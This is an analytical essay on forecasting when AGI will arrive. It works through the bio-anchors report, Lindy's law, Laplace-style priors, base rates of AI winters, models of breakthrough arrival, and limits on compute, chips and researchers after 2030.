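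Nobody knew how much computation that was, so she made six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. *Biological Anchors*, blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, lists the weights she gave them. The amounts below come from a summary by Epoch AI and are counted in arithmetic operations. For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

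| Anchor | What it is based on | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes between birth and age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Like the short horizon, but with feedback after up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
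| Long horizon | The same again, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change has improved an AI's performance. If an AI is learning to write books, its horizon is short when it gets feedback after each sentence and long when it gets feedback only after finishing a whole book.

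The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, the price of computation would fall and companies' spending would grow. The result was about an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

The weights in Cotra's forecast turned out not to matter very much, even though they rest on her judgement and the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. Alexander entered his own weights in her spreadsheet and also changed her assumptions about economic growth, spending, algorithms and the price of computation. Together, these changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

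He returned to the subject in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, when a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. He reported that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

Cotra's biggest mistake was in projecting how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition networks, lowered its rate of progress to be cautious, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her model implied that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it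 actually grew about 10.7-fold.

A rough calculation shows why the growth rate mattered more than the anchors. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, so using the wrong rate shifts the forecast by about ten years. Choosing an anchor a thousand times too large delays the forecast by only about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Errors in the anchors could also cancel out, whereas the growth rate affected every row in the same direction. Weighting scenarios can't correct an error that all of them share, though it does protect against picking the wrong scenario.

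Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research caught this mistake about two years after the report. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran the model with three sets of numbers and got medians of about 2032, 2036 and 2041. For the earliest median, he gave the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined weight of 56%, compared with Cotra's 25%. But in all three he also assumed that algorithms would improve about twice as fast as Cotra had assumed, and that AI would need less computing power relative to the brain, so his results don't show how much the weights contributed. Alexander's analysis suggests it wasn't much.

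### The dispute over the anchors

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that we can learn very little about an AI built in some other way from the computation used by brains or evolution. He expected that if AGI arrived in 2040, its makers would have used a method nobody knew in 2021, so Cotra's figures would apply to the wrong machine. Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict space travel. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, and concludes that people will too once they can build ships the size of the moon.

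Open Philanthropy answered that the report didn't depend on deep learning being the winning method. Cotra had estimated when one crude method would become affordable. Somebody might well find a cheaper one before then, so her date could serve as a rough upper limit. She also saw reasons why the date might be too early, including shortages of data and delays from regulation, so she compromised by treating it as a central estimate. The foundation also doubted that a new paradigm would replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the field's breakthroughs for nearly ten years.

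This defends the report well as an upper limit but defends its median less well. If a method that needs less compute might turn up at any time, AI can arrive early either because deep learning succeeds quickly or because something else does. Suppose deep learning has a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 and all other methods together have a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. Yudkowsky argued along these lines, without the numbers, for dates earlier than the 2050s.

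The same point applies to A and B. The chances in the "Current methods are enough" row should include the possibility that a better method gets there before current methods do.

AGI now looks likely to arrive well before the 2050s, as Yudkowsky expected. But in 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he found no sign of the new paradigm, and larger training runs had kept improving AI at a fairly predictable rate, as Cotra had assumed. The closest thing to a break in the trend came around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. This let AI complete longer tasks, but Alexander didn't think it was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had meant.

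In December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened the argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, saying that Open Philanthropy and Oxford researchers with similar ideas had promoted timelines that were too long. Toby Ord replied with the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a cumulative probability curve for AGI's arrival. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. That date, reached without any anchors, now looks more plausible than Cotra's. This is only weak evidence for trusting intuition over scenarios, since it was one small group and Ord published the results eight years later.

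### Does needing a new paradigm mean a long wait?

People who doubt that current methods are enough often conclude that AGI must be far off. They reason that if nobody knows how to build it, nobody can say how many discoveries remain, and the early dates can be ignored. B's 3% chance by 2030 in the "new paradigm" row reflects this view.

In 2026 Alexander argued against it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He first considers how different a new paradigm would have to be. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of large language models, thinks AGI may still use deep learning but not language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. LeCun would therefore accept an advance about as big as the transformer, while Marcus might want one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

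To estimate the wait for such an advance, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between one big advance and the next. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next arrives within s years is

s / (t + s)

The chance reaches 50% when s equals t, and 25% when s is a third of t. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning. The rest of this table applies the same formula to his other dates:

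| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

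Alexander emphasises the 25% column. Even someone who insists on a new paradigm should see a one-in-four chance of getting it within three to five years, about as long as many believers in language models expect to wait for AGI. But the 75% column leaves a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. The law therefore supports Alexander's claim that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new paradigm, but it also supports the sceptics' view that it could take decades.

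The answer also depends heavily on which row a person picks, and Lindy's law gives no basis for that choice or for assuming that one advance would be enough. If AI needs two separate advances as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once, the chance of having both within three years is 25% × 25%, or about 6%, assuming that finding one doesn't help with the other.

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula gives. Discoveries usually get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas, but the number of AI researchers has grown at a rate he considers unprecedented for a science, and AI may soon do some of the research itself. He also expects companies to put a new idea to use quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but much of that time went into building computing power, which companies now have.

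LeCun's forecast is fairly close to this. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and he has proposed a replacement that learns by observing the world instead of predicting text. Someone who already has a candidate replacement has less reason to expect a long delay than someone who thinks nobody has a good idea yet.

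At the end of 2026, Lindy's law gives a 4/13, or 31%, chance of an advance as big as the transformer by the end of 2030. If B accepts this and assumes that the advance leads to the milestone immediately, B's chance in the "new paradigm" row rises from 3% to 31%, and B's total rises from 18.5% to about 25%. If it takes two years to turn the idea into a finished system, the chance in that row is 2/11, or 18%, and the total is about 22%. Both totals are still far below A's 50.5%.

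Alexander's other argument would move B's estimate much further. He thinks new paradigms matter mainly because they allow scaling (improving AI by using more computation) to continue when an old method stops benefiting from it. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from where it stopped. On this view, the trend continues whether or not current methods are enough, so B would have to use the same 50% chance in every row except the winter, for a total of 42.5%.

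This argument has less evidence behind it. The reasoning models of 2024 fit it fairly well, since a new technique arrived and the trend continued or sped up. But by Astral Codex Ten's own account, scaling has mostly kept working since 2020, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it stops. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap between networks with several layers and modern deep learning, which shows that a good idea can exist for decades before anyone makes it work. Another gap that long seems unlikely, because the field was tiny for most of that time and its computers were weak.

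B should probably raise the 3%, which is hard to defend unless AI needs several large discoveries or companies would take years to develop them. But raising it to 42.5% requires confidence that someone already has the missing idea.

### Leaving room for something not on the list

Any list of scenarios may leave out the one that happens. A war could destroy chip factories, or governments could agree to stop AI development. A forecaster can set aside some weight for "something else", but must then estimate how likely the milestone is in a future nobody has described.

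Suppose A and B each set aside 10% for futures they haven't listed and shrink their other weights in proportion. A's listed scenarios now contribute about 45.5 percentage points to the forecast probability of the milestone, and B's contribute about 16.7. Those are the full forecasts if the milestone is impossible in the unlisted futures. If it's certain in them, the forecasts are 55.5% and 26.7%. The unlisted futures could therefore raise or lower A's forecast by about 5 points, but they could raise B's by about 8 and lower it by less than 2. An incomplete list can shift a low forecast more than the forecaster might expect, mostly upward.

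One cautious option is to use an estimate that ignores the details of AI. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* describes a model by his Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson that considers only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how much effort and computation they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036. Putting 8% into B's extra row gives a total of 17.5%, one point lower than the 18.5% B would get by leaving the row out, which assumes that the unlisted futures are like the average of the listed ones.

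Cotra's spare 10% was less neutral, because she reserved it for the case where AI needs far more computation than any anchor implied, which pushes dates later. She had no matching row for an unexpected shortcut, though she argued that shortcuts and unforeseen obstacles would partly offset each other. Hobbhahn kept the same 10% in all three versions. The surprise came from an assumption that every row shared, so neither had set aside any weight for it. Ege Erdil deals with that kind of error more directly, by splitting his forecast between the case where his model is right and the one where it is wrong.

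Alexander also allows for being wrong, mostly by giving weight to later dates. His *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He attributes the remaining 25% partly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly to respect for intelligent people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. But forecasters can be fundamentally wrong in either direction, and Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

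## How often winters and breakthroughs come, and why the odds may fall after 2030

A gave a winter by the end of 2030 a 5% chance and B gave it 15%, but neither explained where the number came from. One way to get such a number is to use what forecasters call a base rate, which is the number of times something has happened divided by the number of years in which it could have happened. This works for winters but not for AGI, which has a base rate of zero because it has never happened. The aeroplane also had a base rate of zero in 1902, a year before the first powered flight.

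### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a similar problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose all you know about the sun is that it has risen on each of the past three days. Going by frequency alone, you would be certain that it will rise tomorrow, which is too confident after three days. Laplace's solution works as if you had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without:

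P(success on the next trial) = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After three sunrises the chance of a fourth is 4/5, and after a thousand the chance of another is 99.9%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a failed trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. After n failures, the rule gives this chance of at least one success in the next m years:

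m / (n + m + 1)

For the 16 years to the end of 2036, that is 16/81, or 20%.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%; if each lasts two years, it becomes 83%.

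Lindy's law, which Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm, is Laplace's rule with very short trials, so it has the same weakness. In Davidson's example, the law predicts that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about one more, although most buildings last far longer. The shortest waits in Alexander's table are therefore the most doubtful. Only two years have passed since the reasoning models of 2024, and there was never much reason to expect advances of that size every few months.

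### Davidson's choices

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N. The chance of success in the next m years is then

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's answer. To find a better value, Davidson looked at four reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

| Reference class | What he took from it | First-year chance |
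|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes took a median of 75 years; allowing for forgotten failures, perhaps a 25% chance within 100 years | About 1/300 |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Of about ten, he expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
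| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settled about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year | About 1/170 |

He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. At 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4%. The ends of the range give 1.5% and 9%.

The start date matters less when each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, but when Davidson weighted the years this way, all those before 1956 counted as only 139 modern ones, and starting that early lowered the 9% to 5%. Counting every year equally would add thousands of failures and lower it to 0.2%, even though a year in the Bronze Age produced much less new technology than a year in the twentieth century. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's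 became affordable, raises the 9% to 12%.

What counts as a trial matters more. If progress comes from research, a trial could be a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by about 4%, so AI was getting through its trials unusually fast. A trial could also be a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Davidson's estimates for 2036 were:

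| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He averaged the different versions, giving less weight to those in which AGI had a high chance of arriving before 2020, and assigned about 10% to AGI being impossible. This gave the 8% chance of AGI by 2036 that B could use for unlisted futures, with a range from 1% to 18%. According to Karnofsky, the same method gives 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

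### What has happened since 2021

Davidson calculated in advance that his 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It didn't arrive, so anyone who relies only on this method should now use the lower estimate.

The inputs have grown much faster than Davidson assumed. His central version had the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2036. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, last updated in October 2026, puts the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about $40 million and the growth in spending at 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run would cost $1 billion around the end of 2026, ten years earlier than he assumed. Faster growth means more failed trials so far but also more trials in each coming year, and the second effect is larger in his tables.

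A bigger problem is that the method ignores how close AI seems to be to AGI. Davidson acknowledged this, and added that some people consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term numbers too high, because the best systems were far from AGI, but today it probably makes them too low.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a forecaster would need to move from 4.6% to a much higher number:

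new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2036 / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

A probability of 4.6% means odds of about 1 to 21. The progress of the past five years would raise those to even odds if it were about 21 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That is a lot, but the progress has been remarkable. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, decades before AI researchers had expected it to solve one. Davidson's number is still a useful starting point, because people with high forecasts then have to explain which evidence moved them so far from it.

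### Two winters in seventy years

Historians of AI usually count two winters. One began in the mid-1970s, around the time of Lighthill's report, and the other in the late 1980s, when the market for "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, collapsed. Two in the 70 years since 1956 is a rate of 2.9% a year. The chance of at least one new winter in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is

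1 − (68/70)⁴ = 11%

This estimate is about halfway between A's 5% and B's 15%. Because a new winter can't begin during an old one, we could leave out the dozen or so winter years, which raises the figure to about 13%. Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to the count, gives about 15%.

Two winters are too few to determine a rate. If winters came once a century on average, there would be about a one-in-six chance of seeing two or more in 70 years. If they came every 15 years on average, there would be about the same chance of seeing two or fewer. Those rates give a 4% and a 23% chance of a winter in the next four years, so history doesn't rule out either A's number or B's.

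It is also unclear whether the old winters are a good guide to a new one. In the 1970s a few government agencies paid for most AI research, and one critical report could do great damage. Expectations had been very high. Karnofsky places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, though he adds that people often exaggerate how wild the period's best-known predictions were.

AI funding now comes mostly from companies. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion in the full year, mainly in data centres and their chips. This spending has reduced the cash they have left after running costs and investment by 70%, from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.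 In the latest quarter, it was negative at three of the four companies.

Companies in this position depend on investors staying patient, which makes a sudden cut easier to imagine. But customers now pay for AI. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year and says its growth is accelerating. Cutting back would also be expensive because companies have already committed to future purchases, $924 billion worth at Google alone.

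A sharp fall in investment might do less damage than the old winters did. If the four companies halved their spending, they would still invest about $365 billion a year, compared with roughly $250 billion in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The chips they had already bought would keep working. But companies could concentrate on products and cut their most speculative research, which might slow AI progress more than those totals suggest.

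Someone who counts every kind of interruption as a winter should probably estimate a chance above 11%. 80,000 Hours (2025) names a global recession, another pandemic and a war between great powers as events that could stall progress. In February 2025 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 25% chance that Taiwan would be invaded before 2030, and an invasion would probably stop the supply of the most advanced AI chips. The base rate doesn't include these risks because none of them caused the two past winters.

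### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

Breakthroughs are frequent enough for a slightly richer calculation. Suppose they arrive at random, at a steady average rate, like calls to a telephone exchange. If μ is the average number that arrive in a period, then

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−μ)

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ)

where e is about 2.718. If a breakthrough comes every four years on average, μ is 1 for the four years to the end of 2030. If one comes every eight years, μ is 0.5.

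| Average gap between breakthroughs | Chance of at least one by the end of 2030 | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% | 59% |
| 4 years | 63% | 26% |
| 8 years | 39% | 9% |
| 10 years | 33% | 6% |

Two people who agree that AI "needs a breakthrough or two" could therefore put the chance anywhere from 6% to 86%. Requiring two breakthroughs instead of one lowers the chance especially sharply when breakthroughs are rare. With a gap of eight years between them, the chance falls by more than three-quarters.

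The bottom row is close to the 31% that Lindy's law gave for an advance as big as the transformer, but the reasoning is different. The row assumes that advances arrive at random at a known rate, so the nine years since the transformer don't change the odds of another. Lindy's law treats the rate as unknown, so each year without such an advance is evidence that they are rare.

These are only the chances of having the ideas. If turning the last idea into a finished system again takes two years, that idea has to arrive by the end of 2028. That halves μ, so with an average gap of four years, the chance of at least one breakthrough falls to 39% and the chance of at least two falls to 9%.

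### What counts as a breakthrough

80,000 Hours says new "drivers" of progress have recently appeared every one or two years, while fundamental advances such as the transformer or deep learning have appeared about once a decade. The calculation depends most on which of these rates is used. The number of drivers is also debatable. The article lists teaching models to reason and letting them think for longer as separate drivers, but both became important with the same OpenAI model, o1, in 2024. Counting them as one makes the average time between drivers longer.

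People also tend to recognise breakthroughs in hindsight. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation, and the transformer's importance became clear only later. Some recent idea may be just as important but not yet be on anyone's list of breakthroughs, which would make the recent rate look lower than it is.

Most breakthroughs won't solve the problem holding AI back. If a breakthrough arrives every two years on average but only one in three solves that problem, a useful one arrives every six years. The chance of getting at least one useful breakthrough by the end of 2030 is then 49%, compared with 86% if every breakthrough were useful.

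80,000 Hours doubts that breakthroughs arrive at random. Like Alexander, it expects researchers to find a new method when an old one starts to yield less progress. If so, a breakthrough is more likely at those times than the average rate implies. Researchers are already working on the best-known gaps, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning after training. But they have known about both for years, so effort alone doesn't guarantee a solution within four years.

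AI could also make breakthroughs more frequent by doing research itself. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If breakthroughs also became twice as frequent, the average gap between them would fall from eight years to four, and the chance of at least two by the end of 2030 would rise from 9% to 26%.

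Much of the faster progress may come from writing code and running experiments more quickly, so big ideas may not become more frequent. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence that AI can find new ideas, but they come from a field where answers are easy to check. An idea for training AI may look good in a small test and fail in a large one, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If computing power is the main constraint, extra researchers, human or artificial, add little. It seems reasonable to raise the estimated rate of big ideas somewhat, but it wouldn't necessarily double if overall progress did.

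### Why the yearly chance may fall

The hazard rates so far have either stayed constant or changed only because trials failed, but a rate can also change because of changes in the world. Davidson tried versions of his model in which AGI needs several separate achievements. In these versions, the yearly chance of AGI starts near zero because nobody can complete all the achievements at once. It then rises for decades before slowly declining.

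80,000 Hours argues that if AI hasn't reached AGI before growth in computing power and the research workforce slows, the chance of getting there in any given year will drop. The total computing power available for AI is growing threefold a year and the workforce is growing quickly too, but neither can keep growing at this pace for long.

The yearly chance of reaching AGI can fall even though companies will have far more computing power in 2035 than today. Suppose nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, and the answer could lie anywhere across many powers of ten. Each doubling then has roughly the same chance of being the one that is enough, so the yearly chance depends on the number of doublings in a year. Tripling each year is about 1.6 doublings a year, and growing by 50% is about 0.6. Slowing from the first rate to the second would cut a yearly chance of 12% to a little over 4%.

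### The limits on money, chips and researchers

The case for a slowdown has several parts, and they don't all point to the same date.

Money was once the most obvious limit. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in the computation used for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns mostly from text) would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* was more optimistic in 2025, finding that training could use 1,000 times as much computation by 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that revenue might justify the expense. In August 2026, Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle (*AI data centers*).

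Spending is still rising quickly, but its growth rate may have peaked. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analyst firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large American and Chinese companies to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion. TrendForce had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027.

Chips may be a harder limit than money. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and until recently most of its advanced factories mainly made chips for mobile phones. The supply of AI chips could therefore grow much faster than total chip production, by taking a larger share of those factories' capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already use about half of that capacity, so their share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines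 that only the Dutch company ASML makes. 80,000 Hours suggests that chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a little over 50% a year.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, leaves more room for growth. It calculates that half of the world's capacity in these machines could produce 390–430 gigawatts of AI computing power between 2026 and 2031, somewhat more than the 373 gigawatts it projects. But it warns that memory or chip packaging could run short first.

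The leading AI companies have a similar one-off source of growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that their computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it. Within a few years they may have taken most of what is available. Total investment would then have to accelerate to keep up the pace, from a level already close to $1 trillion a year.

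Building also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives lead times of almost zero for renting chips, about six months for buying tens of thousands of them, one to two years for building a data centre and four to five years for building a chip factory. Investors also want to see returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds about a year of delay, which would push OpenAI's first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

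There's little sign of that delay yet. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Companies can build faster than usual, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it finished a huge data centre in 122 days. But Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

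The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until 2030, then more slowly in the early 2030s. It estimates that progress that would otherwise take two years would take three to five if only growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed sharply.

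Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this relationship in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. Under those assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the task length AI can handle. They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, they forecast that AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast delay was seven years if AI had to succeed 80% of the time.

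Those dates are probably too late, because the trend they are based on has since sped up. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone, which they acknowledge is debatable. If it does so before the slowdown, the delays they project may never occur. Large revenues could also help pay for more chip production and electricity. 80,000 Hours notes that TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, and that electricity is a small enough part of the cost of AI for companies to pay two or three times the usual price.

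But these possibilities raise the later hazard rates less than they might seem to, because the hazard rate for 2033 applies only if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of that year. In most worlds where it hasn't, AI also hasn't taken over AI research or earned its makers trillions of dollars. Someone can therefore expect rapid progress before 2030 and still think the yearly chance of AGI will be low afterwards if that progress doesn't come.

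### From changing odds to a date

To turn changing hazard rates into a median year, a forecaster multiplies the chances of the milestone not arriving. Suppose the chance is 12% a year from 2027 to 2030 and 4% a year after that. The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived at the end of 2030 is

0.88⁴ = 0.60

The forecaster then multiplies by 0.96 for each further year until the result reaches 0.5. That takes about four and a half years, so the median is mid-2035. With 8% a year until 2030 and 4% afterwards, the median is late 2039.

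| Yearly chance | Arrived by the end of 2030 | Median | Arrived by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% throughout | 40% | Mid-2032 | 95% |
| 12%, then 4% from 2031 | 40% | Mid-2035 | 73% |
| 8% throughout | 28% | Spring 2035 | 86% |
| 8%, then 4% from 2031 | 28% | Late 2039 | 68% |

The slowdown delays the median by about three years in one case and four and a half in the other. It affects the later dates more. At a steady 12%, the chance of still waiting at the end of 2050 is 5%, but with the slowdown it is 27%.

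The two middle rows have almost the same median, but one person thinks AI will probably either succeed soon or take a long time, while the other expects steady odds. If they compared only their medians, they would think they agreed.

80,000 Hours expects a gentler decline than these examples. It gives 40% to a "fast" scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years, 30% to a "medium" one before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, the yearly chance of transformative effects is about 16% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. 80,000 Hours says these probabilities can move by 25 points from day to day, so the size of the decline is very uncertain.

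### What a year without AGI should change

A year without AGI moves the median back by exactly one year if the hazard rate is constant and known, and by more if the rate is about to fall. In the example of 12% followed by 4%, each year without AGI before 2031 delays the median by about three years, because a year at 12% carries about as much probability as three years at 4%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the median will have moved from mid-2035 to the end of 2047. The original numbers already implied this delay, as they did in Kokotajlo's forecast.

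Nobody knows the hazard rate, so a year without AGI is also evidence about the rate. How much a forecaster should revise their estimate of it depends on how confident they were. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. A traveller who began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day should now give it 1/12. One who began at 1/50 should lower it only to 1/60, because ten dry days are about what that traveller expected.

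Suppose you think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 while the other gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the probability you give to the first forecaster being right should fall from 50% to 31%. But if their yearly chances are 12% and 4%, even four years without the milestone should lower that probability only to 41%. Davidson drew a similar lesson from the decades since 1956. The failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to doubt very high forecasts, but it can't justify very low ones. A forecast of 1% by 2036 has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

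Even in a year when AGI doesn't arrive, other news can be a good reason to expect it sooner. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours writer predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached the top of the test by September 2026, so it was reasonable to move the AGI forecast earlier even though AGI hadn't arrived.

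### Which past cases are relevant?

All these rates depend on someone deciding which past cases resemble the present one. Critics of Davidson's report attacked that decision from several directions.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's report, objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method "useless". Davidson accepts that AI research isn't literally a series of independent attempts. He answers that the first-year chance comes from a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success within 100 years. Someone who starts from that judgement gets nearly the same forecast whether the trials last a month or a year. This answers the objection about trials, but the forecast still depends on the 25% estimate.

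A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to other ambitious technologies, including mind reading and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If the method predicts that several of these will arrive soon, something is wrong with it. Davidson's second reference class is meant to prevent such predictions. Ten such projects, each with a 1/300 chance of success per year, would produce about one success every 30 years, which is believable. With the 1/66 annual chance that Laplace's rule gave AGI, they would produce one every six or seven years.

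Another commenter in the same discussion argued for much earlier dates, on the grounds that the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive has been growing exponentially. If that continues, most people who ever ask the question will ask it shortly before AGI arrives, so for a typical member of that group, AGI is probably about one doubling away. But people could have made the same argument during every earlier AI boom, and they would have been wrong each time. The argument gives most people who ask the right answer only because so many of them ask shortly before AGI arrives, and nobody can use it to tell whether the current boom is the last.

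Base rates can also go out of date. Davidson's figure for mathematics, one open conjecture in 170 settled each year, came from a time when only people worked on conjectures. The two AI winters happened when the field had few paying customers. Someone worried about today's spending might learn more from the railway boom of the 1840s or the telecoms boom of the 1990s, which both ended in a crash but left behind networks that people kept using. Including them in the base rate would give a much higher chance of a crash than 11%, but it would also suggest that a crash need not stop the technology.

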